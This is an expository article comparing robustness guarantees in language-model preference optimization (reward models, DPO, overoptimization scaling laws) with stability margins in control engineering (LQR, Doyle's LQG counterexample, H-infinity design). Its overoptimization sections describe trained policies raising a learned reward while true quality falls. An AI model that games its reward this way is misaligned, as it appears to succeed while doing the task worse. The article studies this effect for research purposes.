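# What provable robustness in preference optimization does and does not guarantee

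## Preference optimization and what a robustness guarantee says

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response they chose. Developers use it to turn a system that predicts text into one that follows instructions. Because a limited number of comparisons has to represent everything people might want, the model can drift towards responses that do well on the score learned from those comparisons and badly by any other measure. Theorists have therefore designed training methods with proofs that, if certain assumptions hold, errors in the learned score can worsen the model's responses by no more than a stated amount. Control engineering, which is used to design autopilots and thermostats, sought such proofs decades earlier, though the two fields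 may or may not be alike in the ways that matter.

### Training on comparisons

OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3 into its InstructGPT models, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the second network's scores for its responses. The contractors preferred the responses of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

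A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, and theorists call a model viewed this way a policy. The reference policy is the model before preference training, and it usually also writes the responses that people compare. The second network is called the reward model.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that behind the choices lies a true reward r*(x, y), a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, and that a person picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

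exp r*(x, y₁) / [exp r*(x, y₁) + exp r*(x, y₂)].

This equals σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%. Nobody ever observes r*. Fitting the reward model r means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, minimizing the average of

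−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost.

These formulas depend only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so the data cannot determine that constant, and it does not matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly points out that a learned reward that is wrong by a constant still ranks every response correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The dangerous errors are those that favour some responses over others.

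The third step looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy π_ref rarely produces. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses and may be wrong about very different ones.

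This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward sits in an exponent, divided by β. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one a single point higher. With β = 1 the trained policy favours the worse response by 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1 it does so by about 22,000 to 1.

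Direct preference optimization, or DPO, turns the formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the result into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

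DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses, but it still relies on the assumptions of the three-step procedure. It has the same objective, with the same Bradley-Terry model and the same β, and the policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref).

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. Measuring it with real people is expensive because each measurement needs new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized policies against the trained models. During that optimization, they used the gold model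 only to score the policies' responses.

The learned reward went on climbing as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward climbed too, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

with constants a and b that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. There the curve was R(d) = d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/2b and has lost the entire gain by twice that distance. They had settled on this second formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the damage came later. More comparisons helped as well, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better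 than chance.

Two of Gao and colleagues' observations bear directly on proofs of robustness. First, the KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Second, they attribute most of the decline in gold reward to the policy leaving the region that the training data covered. For instance, when longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may keep adding points for length long after extra length has stopped helping. If the learned reward were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would be less efficient, but the gold reward would never decline.

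The gold model's labels always matched its own preferences, so the curve leaves out any additional error from human labellers choosing something other than what they want. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

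Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data enters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealized setting with normally distributed rewards. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method whatever can improve the average reward by more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of the rewards and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimization. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted growth with √log M well. That is very slow growth. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest, a factor of 500, raises √log M by about 40%, so collecting more data is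 a weak remedy on its own.

As of 2026, the gap between learned and gold reward persists, but gold reward does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward, which levelled off under a standard KL penalty. By contrast, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.33 between training steps 15 and 45 while its training reward rose.

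### What a guarantee covers

A robustness guarantee is a statement that holds for every member of an uncertainty set, the collection of rewards (or data distributions, or physical systems) that the designer is prepared to face. For preference optimization it typically takes the form

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε.

Here J(π) is the average true reward of a policy, π̂ is the trained policy, and π* is the comparator policy that the guarantee measures it against. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this kind for a modified DPO, which they call "provably robust to overoptimization". Their uncertainty set is implicit. The true reward may be any function between zero and a fixed maximum, provided that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and that the class of policies meets certain conditions. The number of comparisons needed for a given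 ε depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, which is the average, over the comparator's responses, of the ratio of the comparator's probability for a response to the reference policy's. This coefficient is large when the comparator relies on responses that are rare in the data.

Other methods define the set explicitly. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) build the set around the learned reward. In the version they implement, the set contains every reward whose scores for the responses to a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total.

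Suppose a reward model scores a long answer 3 and a short answer 2. Its developers believe the first score is accurate to within two points and the second to within half a point, so the long answer's true value could be anywhere from 1 to 5 and the short answer's anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. Ordinary training favours the long answer because its score is higher. A method based on pessimism, the principle of maximizing the worst-case value, chooses the short answer because its lowest possible value is 1.5, compared with 1 for the long answer.

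The guarantee applies only if the set contains the true reward. If the short answer is really worth 0, the floor of 1.5 does not apply, even though the proof is correct. Checking this takes evidence about how reward models go wrong, which the proof cannot provide.

*What quantity is guaranteed?* The floor of 1.5 is a bound on value. One could instead bound regret, which is how far the chosen answer falls short of the better one once the true scores are known. The short answer can turn out up to 3.5 points worse than the long one (1.5 against 5), while the long answer can turn out at most 1.5 points worse than the short one (1 against 2.5). By this measure the long answer is the safer choice, even though the data and the uncertainty set are the same. J is also an average over prompts and responses, so a small ε does not rule out a rare, terrible response.

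Guarding against the worst case can lower the reward. If the reward model was right, picking the short answer loses a point. The loss can be larger than the damage it was meant to prevent. In experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, training for the worst-case value reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.43 for their own method, which limits regret. Widening the uncertainty set makes it more likely to contain the truth but usually increases the loss.

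### Terms from control engineering

Control engineers ask similar questions about machines, and an electric hotplate with a thermostat can illustrate their terms. The plate is the plant, which means the thing being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, which measures the temperature and sets the heater. The heater changes the temperature, which in turn affects the heater's setting, and this loop is called feedback.

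Boyd's *Feedback control systems* gives the example of heating a plate to 150°F in a room at 70°F. The designer believes that each watt raises the plate's temperature by one degree. This is the nominal model, the single model for which the design is right. A controller with no sensor would supply a constant 80 watts, so if each watt really adds only 0.9 degrees, the plate stops 8 degrees short. Suppose a controller with a sensor adds, on top of the 80 watts, another 10 watts for every degree that is missing. This factor of 10 is the gain, and it cuts the error to less than one degree without correcting the model.

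This calculation ignores the lag in a real plate's response. Because of that lag, a high gain keeps the heater on too long, so the temperature overshoots, and then the correction overshoots too. Åström and Murray (2008) remark in *Feedback Systems* that this is why a good thermostat switches the heater off before the room reaches its target. If the swings grow, the system is unstable. The stability margin is how far the real system can differ from the nominal model before it becomes unstable. One common measure is the gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before instability sets in. Åström and Murray regard values between 2 and 5 as reasonable. A 1978 result showed that a controller can be optimal for its nominal model and still have almost no margin.

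Control theory also has guarantees in the sense defined above. Åström and Murray derive a limit, at each frequency, on how far the plant can deviate from the nominal model, and the loop stays stable for every deviation below that limit. Here the set consists of plants, and the guaranteed quantity is stability, which is a much weaker guarantee than temperature accuracy.

They also describe two plants that respond almost identically to the same input without feedback, yet only one is stable when feedback is added. A model can thus fit passive observations very well and still be a poor guide to what happens once something acts on it. Likewise, a reward model can be accurate on held-out comparisons and still be a poor guide under optimization.

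The analogy with a thermostat is limited because a thermostat measures the real temperature continuously, while training on a fixed set of comparisons never measures the true reward again once labelling ends. In that respect, it resembles Boyd's controller without a sensor, even though its usual name includes "human feedback". Developers can close the loop by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and fitting a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through preference training.

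## Optimal controllers that had no stability margin

The 1978 result concerned a design method that control theorists had been developing since about 1960. The designer writes down a model of the plant and a function that penalises poor behaviour, and a calculation returns the controller with the lowest penalty. In *Optimal Linear Control*, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979) list the benefits this method promised, including guaranteed stability, and add that with few exceptions nobody had obtained them. They worked at Honeywell, where a programme for the US Office of Naval Research had aimed since 1974 to turn the theory into something practising engineers would use. The programme initially assumed that it would be enough to study plants whose sensors measure the complete state, but the stability guarantee turned out to depend on having those complete measurements.

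### The guarantee with full measurement

The state of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines what the plant does next. For a cart on a track, these are its position and velocity. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a controller for plants whose state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control input and the matrices A and B make up the nominal model. It minimizes the total over time of

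xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

Q sets the penalty for letting the state stray from zero, and R sets the penalty for control effort. The optimal controller multiplies each component of the state by a fixed number and adds up the results, so u = −Lx for some row of numbers L.

This cost does not include model errors, and the calculation treats A and B as exact. LQR controllers still tolerate large errors. The loop stays stable if the actuator is stronger than modeled by any factor, or if it has lost up to half its strength. It also stays stable if signals going round the loop lag by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle) more than modeled. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) still include this guarantee.

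The proof for a single input is due to Rudolf Kalman, and Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, gives a version for several inputs. Imagine cutting the loop just before the actuator and feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and arrives back at the cut with a different size and timing. A complex number g(ω) records both changes, with its sign chosen so that g = −1 means the wave returns exactly as it left. If someone then closed the cut, the wave would sustain itself, which is the borderline between stability and instability. Kalman showed that every LQR loop satisfies

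|1 + g(ω)| ≥ 1 at all frequencies,

so g never comes within one unit of −1.

If the actuator's gain is multiplied by m, the wave sustains itself when m·g = −1, which means g = −1/m. For every m above one half, −1/m lies between −2 and 0, so it is less than one unit from −1. Since g is always at least one unit from −1, no such change of gain can bring the loop to the borderline. The phase margin comes from the same inequality. A pure shift in timing can turn g into −1 only if g has size one, and any such g is at least 60 degrees around the circle from −1.

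The tolerance for lost gain is useful in practice because an actuator at its limit responds less than the controller commands, much as if its gain had fallen. Lehtomaki mentions a study of the Trident submarine's automatic depth-keeping controller in which one of the two control surfaces reached its limit and the loop became unstable. That study prompted much of the later work on margins.

Even with full measurement, the guarantee requires R to be diagonal if there are several inputs. Lehtomaki constructs an example with a non-diagonal R in which an arbitrarily small gain error makes the LQR controller unstable. He also points out that no physical plant can withstand an unlimited increase in gain. At high enough frequencies the phase of its response is completely uncertain, so somewhere the actual g will cross the stretch of the number line that the proof rules out.

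### Estimating the state

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. In the two teaching experiments that the MIT notes describe, they measure two of the three state components of a magnetic levitation rig and only the angle of a propeller arm, and all the measurements are noisy. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant. The copy's state x̂ serves as the estimate, and it changes at the rate

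Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂),

where y is the measurement and Cx̂ is the value that the copy predicts for it. The correction gain K depends on how strong the designer takes the noise to be. A noisy plant with a good sensor calls for a large K, so that the estimate follows the measurements closely.

Feeding x̂ into the LQR controller in place of x gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. A theorem called the separation principle establishes that this combination is optimal for the noisy problem, even though the designer works out the controller and the filter separately. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQR's guaranteed stability margins do not carry over to LQG, which has no guaranteed margins.

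### Doyle's example

Doyle proved this with a plant that has two states, one input and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v.

Here w is random noise of strength σ that disturbs both states equally, and v is measurement noise of strength 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means the designer cares much more about the state than control effort. Without control, the plant is unstable.

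The optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by the same amount, d(y − x̂₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The formulas for f and d look alike because the estimation problem in this example is a mirror image of the control problem.

Suppose that the real actuator multiplies every command by m, while the filter's copy of the plant still has m = 1. Plant and filter together have four states, and their motions grow or shrink like exp(st), where s is a root of a fourth-degree polynomial. The full working in *no gain margins lqg* (2017) gives it as

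s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part, and for that every coefficient has to be positive. Only the last two contain m, so two necessary conditions on the gain error are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

Take q = σ = 1. Then d and f are both about 4.24, and df is about 17.9. The condition on the constant term gives m < 1 + 1/17.9, or about 1.056. An actuator 6% stronger than its nominal value therefore makes the optimal controller unstable. By comparison, Åström and Murray recommend a gain margin of at least 2.

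On the other side, the condition on the coefficient of s gives m > 0.875. That is too generous, because positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. For a fourth-degree polynomial with c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃ as the coefficients of 1, s, s² and s³, the Routh-Hurwitz criterion also requires

c₁(c₂c₃ − c₁) > c₃²c₀.

This fails once m drops to about 0.921. The loop therefore survives a loss of gain of just under 8%.

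With full measurement, the same plant and cost give the polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every m above 2/f, or 0.47 when q = 1. There is no upper limit on m, consistent with the LQR guarantee.

Larger values of q and σ make matters worse. Solving the conditions for several values gives the following limits on m:

| q = σ | d = f | Stable range with the filter | Stable range with full measurement |
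|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 to 1.056 | above 0.47 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.938 to 1.007 | above 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

The permitted increase is 1/(df), so it approaches zero as either q or σ grows without limit. The permitted decrease approaches zero when both do. Since d and f are always greater than 4, the loop can never withstand an increase of more than 6.25% or a decrease of more than 12.5%, however small q and σ are.

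Engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort, or assumed more noise in the plant, as an informal way to make a design less sensitive. Doyle pointed out that in this example both adjustments shrink the stability margins.

### Why optimality did not help

The trouble comes from the copy of the model inside the filter. Write e = x − x̂ for the error of the estimate. Leaving out the noise, subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's shows that e changes at the rate

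(A − KC)e + (m − 1)Bu.

If m = 1, the last term is zero and the error dies away whatever the controller does. The fourth-degree polynomial then splits into two stable factors, s² + (f − 2)s + 1 for the controller and s² + (d − 2)s + 1 for the filter, so a designer can work on the two parts separately. If m differs from 1, every command pushes the estimate away from the truth, and the estimate determines the next command. The model error thus creates a second feedback loop that appears in neither design. The loop's strength in the polynomial is (m − 1)df, so when a forceful controller is combined with a fast filter, a tiny error in the gain has a large effect.

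Lehtomaki shows that LQR's margins still hold at a point inside the LQG controller, where the filter passes its estimate on. They would also hold at the actuator if the filter contained an exact model of the altered plant, but then there would be no model error to guard against. LQR and LQG are each optimal for their own problem, but only LQR has guaranteed margins. That guarantee depended on full measurement, though it was easy to attribute it to optimality.

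Doyle concluded that designers using LQG "are obliged to test their margins for each specific design", as designers using older methods had always done. This is weaker than claiming that LQG controllers are fragile. Lehtomaki notes that some have better margins than the corresponding controller with full measurement. He also reproduces a published design with a phase margin of less than 10 degrees, and warns that such controllers can look perfectly reasonable if one examines only the nominal system's response over time.

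### Recovering the margins

Doyle's plant isn't difficult to control. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, combines the measured error with its integral and rate of change, and it can keep the plant stable for every m above 0.33 with a phase margin of 46 degrees. The noise in the example is odd because a single disturbance w enters both states at once, whereas textbook designs usually assume either a disturbance that enters with the control input or independent disturbances in each state.

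This makes a large difference to what a designer can do about the margins. If the noise arrives only with the control input, and q = σ = 1, the stable range for m is 0.91 to 1.08, which is hardly better than in Doyle's version. Raising σ in the filter calculation to a million widens the range to 0.52 to 6.05. With σ at a trillion, the range is 0.47 to 167 and the phase margin is 61 degrees, which are practically the margins of LQR. In Doyle's version, with q still 1, the same σ reduces the tolerable increase in gain to about two parts in ten million.

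The reason is that w affects y as if its rate of change, rather than w itself, had been added to the control input. A filter designed for such noise makes almost no allowance for slow, steady disturbances, however large σ is. But when the gain is too high, the loop fails by drifting slowly, because the constant term of the polynomial is the one that changes sign.

Raising σ in this way is a recognized technique called loop transfer recovery. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979), published a year after the counterexample, describes it as a procedure that gradually gives a controller with an estimator the loop behaviour of one with full measurement. The designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input, in the filter calculation only, and increases it until the margins are acceptable. The real plant is no noisier than before, so the designer has deliberately made the filter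 suboptimal for the actual noise. Harvey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate.

According to Lehtomaki, recovery requires a minimum-phase plant, which excludes plants that first move the wrong way in response to a command. It restores the margins at either the plant's input or its output, but not necessarily at both.

The counterexample's practical importance is less clear than its mathematics. LQG-type control is now widely used, much of it inside model predictive control, which recalculates the best sequence of future inputs at every step. This suggests that engineers who choose sensible weights and check their margins don't often encounter systems like Doyle's. But stability proofs for model predictive control commonly assume that every state is measured perfectly, so they are open to the 1978 objection once someone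 adds an estimator.

Doyle later became harsher about the original guarantee. In *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996), he called the LQR margins "of no practical value" and the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". By then the field had moved on to designing for the worst case within a stated set of plants. His verdict seems too strong for plants whose sensors measure everything, but it fits Lehtomaki's point about high frequencies. Even an infinite margin against changes in gain assumes that everything else is exactly as modelled, and the real plant may differ in some other way.

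### The same fragility in learned controllers

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) tested whether a controller learned by trial and error, rather than designed from a model as in LQG, would avoid the problem. It used a version of Doyle's plant that is sampled and controlled ten times a second, with σ and q both set to 1,000. For this version, the optimal LQG controller is stable only for gains between 0.980 and 1.0007 times the nominal value.

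Venkataraman and Seiler's learned policy received only the noisy measurements. It had four adjustable numbers and no built-in model of the plant. The search began from 30,000 random settings and took 100 steps toward higher reward from each. To save computing time, they calculated the reward exactly from the plant's equations instead of estimating it from many simulated runs, as reinforcement learning normally would, so the search used more accurate rewards than usual. The best policy performed 8.3% worse than the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.963 and 1.011. That range is somewhat wider than for LQG but still too narrow to be useful in practice. A policy trained in simulation could fail on the real machine, or a policy trained on one robot could fail on the next one off the production line.

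Adding more process noise during training makes the margins on this plant smaller, as Doyle's formulas predict. Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the gain, because a gain error changes the loop itself, while noise only enters it from outside. During training they multiplied the control input by 1 + δ, drawing δ at random between −b and b. As they increased b from zero to 0.4, the margins widened and performance on the nominal plant got worse. The designer can choose how much performance to give up, but the method comes with no proof of how large a margin a given b will produce.

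They repeated the experiment on a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration. The optimal LQG controller tolerated combined changes in gain and phase only up to a factor of 1.009, so this fragility is not limited to Doyle's unstable plant. In 25 runs, policies trained without gain variation tolerated factors between 1.013 and 1.31. These policies were too simple to reproduce the LQG controller exactly, which shows that a learned policy can be fragile without reaching the exact optimum.

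More data helps, but a fragile plant can demand a great deal of it. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study a learner that receives N recorded runs of a plant with an unknown parameter and must then commit to a fixed linear controller. Once N is large enough, no learning method can guarantee an average excess cost over the optimum, across plants close to the one in question, below

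H / (4·N·I).

Here I measures how much a single run reveals about the unknown parameter, and H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer gets that parameter wrong. In their variant of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the input gain, which Doyle multiplied by m. They set both the cost of control and the strength of the measurement noise to ρ and let ρ shrink. H then grows in proportion to ρ^(−3/2), so dividing ρ by 100 multiplies H by about 1,000. The plant can therefore become arbitrarily hard to learn.

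With abundant data, fitting a model and using its optimal controller as if the fit were exact does about as well as any method can, with an excess cost that approaches twice the lower bound. The bound applies only after the number of runs, N, passes a threshold that depends on the plant and on how the data were collected. With fewer runs, a fixed robust controller that does not use the data may be hard to beat.

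## Worst-case controllers and the performance they gave up

A fixed robust controller has to work on every plant in a stated set, so its designer starts from that set rather than a single best guess. H-infinity control became the main way to do this for linear plants. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, traces it to a 1979 conference paper by George Zames. In the journal version, *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981), Zames pointed out that LQG and its relatives assume a disturbance with known statistics, while an audio engineer may face a narrow hum anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. These methods also made it hard to express that a plant's response lies within a tolerance band. Zames instead described the plant as a "ball", meaning a nominal model and every model within some distance of it, and showed that this uncertainty reduces what feedback can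 achieve.

### The small-gain theorem

Defining a ball requires a measure of distance. The H-infinity norm of a stable system, or its size for short, is its largest amplification of a sine wave across all frequencies. The distance between two models is the size of their difference.

Now connect two stable systems in a loop. M contains everything the designer has modelled, including the controller, and Δ is the model error. One trip round the loop multiplies a signal by at most q, the size of M times the size of Δ. If q is less than 1, all the trips together add up to at most

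1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

times the original signal, so nothing can build up and the loop is stable. This is the small-gain theorem. It requires no knowledge of Δ beyond its stability and its size. Zames and Irwin Sandberg had developed it in the 1960s, but according to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, control theorists in 1975 still saw it as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists".

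The condition is also necessary when the set contains every stable system Δ of size up to δ. Once the size of M times δ reaches 1, some Δ in the set can send a wave back at full strength and in phase with the original, so the guarantee fails. Doyle credits robust control with adding this converse to the older theory.

The designer's task is then to find a controller that makes M small. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) gave the standard solution. The designer chooses a target γ for the size of M and solves two Riccati equations, the kind of matrix equation that also yields the gains of LQR and the Kalman filter. A controller that meets the target exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions and all eigenvalues of the product of those solutions are smaller than γ². The designer can lower γ until this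 test fails. The same equations arise in a game where one player picks the disturbance that makes the output largest and the other picks the control that keeps it small. As γ goes to infinity, the designer asks for no worst-case protection and the standard solution becomes the LQG controller.

The method also applies this worst-case measure to noise, which reduces performance. Suppose one design halves disturbances at most frequencies but amplifies them fourfold in a band covering 1% of the range, while another leaves every frequency unchanged. Under noise spread evenly over the range, the first design's output is 36% smaller. H-infinity control still ranks the second higher, because its peak amplification is 1 rather than 4. In 1996, Doyle wrote in retrospect that "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." He meant that designers could treat noise and model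 error with the same mathematics. Without that advantage, he conceded, planning for noise concentrated at the worst frequency would seem misguided. By then, new methods could analyse ordinary random noise on the worst plant in a set, but some questions about using them to design controllers remained open.

### A worked trade-off

The cost of guarding against model error shows up even in a very simple loop. Take a plant with the response 1/(s + 1). A constant input of one unit eventually raises the output by one unit, and 63% of the rise happens in the first unit of time. The controller multiplies the gap between the requested and actual output by a constant k. When the loop settles, the output y satisfies y = k(r − y), where r is the request, so the shortfall is a fraction

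1/(1 + k)

of the request. A gain of 10 leaves a shortfall of 9.1%, and a gain of 100 leaves 1%. On the nominal model every positive k is stable, so the designer would choose a huge one.

Now let the real plant be 1/(s + 1) + Δ, where Δ is any stable system of size up to δ. Seen from Δ, the rest of the loop amplifies a wave of frequency ω by

k · √[(1 + ω²) / ((1 + k)² + ω²)].

The magnitude of M's response rises from k/(1 + k) for a constant signal towards k at very high frequencies, so M has size k. Stability for the whole set therefore requires kδ < 1, so the gain k must stay below 1/δ. This keeps the nominal shortfall above δ/(1 + δ). If the true plant is as weak as the set allows, with a steady response of 1 − δ, the shortfall is above δ.

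| Allowed error δ | Gain must stay below | Shortfall on the nominal plant | Shortfall on the weakest plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | above 1.0% | above 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | above 9.1% | above 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | above 33% | above 50% |

The restriction guards against a real instability. With δ = 0.1 and k = 11, the error −0.1/(1 + 0.001s) makes the loop unstable. A plant with this error first moves slightly the wrong way when its input rises, and a high-gain controller reacts to that movement before the main response arrives.

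These percentages hold only for a constant controller. A controller of the form c(s + 1)/s, which includes an integral of the error, removes the steady shortfall for any δ below 1. But it still needs cδ < 1, which limits its speed, because c is the rate at which the nominal loop closes the gap. With δ = 0.5, the loop must be less than twice as fast as the plant alone.

Suppose instead that the designer knew the error to be a non-negative constant a. The constant-gain loop then has a single root, at

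s = −1 − k/(1 + ka),

which is negative for every positive k. A gain of 1,000 would be safe and would leave a shortfall of at most 0.1%. A designer who had used the ball with δ = 0.5 would have accepted a shortfall of at least a third on the nominal plant to guard against plants that could not occur.

### Structured uncertainty

An uncertainty set is structured if it reflects such knowledge about the form of the error, not only its size. Sometimes moving the centre of the ball is enough. If a lies between 0 and 1, the designer can take 1/(s + 1) + 0.5 as the nominal model and allow errors of size up to 0.5. The small-gain test then succeeds for every k, although the ball is the same size as the one that limited k to 2.

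More often, the designer knows where the errors enter. An aircraft with two actuators may have a gain error in each, but a command to one does not leak into the other. An ordinary ball around the two-actuator model includes such leaks, so the small-gain test may reject a good controller. The structured singular value, written μ, avoids this by considering only errors of the permitted form. At each frequency, it is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest such error that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. If any error is permitted, μ equals the ordinary size of M. Restricting the form can make μ smaller.

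Safonov and Fan date the structured version of the problem to 1975 and the symbol μ to 1982. Engineers usually bound μ by rescaling the signals between M and the separate errors, looking for the scaling that makes M smallest. Doyle showed that this bound equals μ when there are at most three separate errors, each with unknown size and phase. He and two colleagues also found that the same calculation can include a performance requirement as an additional, fictitious error.

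However, a narrow set can assume more than is known. *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, a software guide, recommends adding a few percent of unmodelled dynamics to such a set and recalculating. It treats a large drop in the margin as a sign that the first answer depended heavily on the error model. In the worked example, adding an arbitrary stable error of size 0.05 to the non-negative constant brings back a limit of k < 20.

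### Bode's integral

Some limits come from the plant and apply to every controller, however its designer arrived at it. Hendrik Bode found the best known of these limits. Let S(ω) be the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1 and does harm where it is above. For a loop whose plant and controller both have finite bandwidth,

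∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π · (sum of the unstable growth rates),

where an unstable growth rate is a number p such that some motion of the plant or controller, left alone, grows like exp(pt). If there are none, the integral is zero, and every improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others. If there are some, the deterioration outweighs the improvement. The worked example escapes this rule, with |S| below 1 at all frequencies, only because it leaves out the lags that every real sensor and actuator adds.

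*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, is about this integral. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not remove it. His main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings and an instability that grew at a rate of 6 per second. Its flexible fuselage and its computers' sampling rate made the loop unpredictable above about 40 radians per second, so nearly all the dirt had to fit below that frequency. The integral requires 6π, or about 19, and good performance up to 3 radians per second adds another 3. Spread over 40 radians per second, that makes ln|S| about 0.55 and |S| about 1.7, close to Stein's figure of 1.75.

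At that level, Stein could obtain a phase margin of at most 35 degrees, while the military specification required 45. Several teams had worked on the design with modern optimization tools and realized only late that no controller could meet the specification. The aircraft flew because it received an exemption.

Some theorists had argued that Bode's integral isn't really restrictive, because a designer can spread the deterioration thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein replied that even a thin spread requires the loop to follow its design precisely across that whole range, which physical hardware does not do. In *40 years of robust control*, Doyle (2014) asked whether μ and H-infinity were a cure for everything and answered "Yes! Or so it seemed at the time", then "No!" He also gave a bound for balancing a stick by eye. With a reaction delay of τ, the peak amplification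 of sensor noise is at least exp(pτ), whatever the controller. For τ = 0.3 seconds, the bound is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one.

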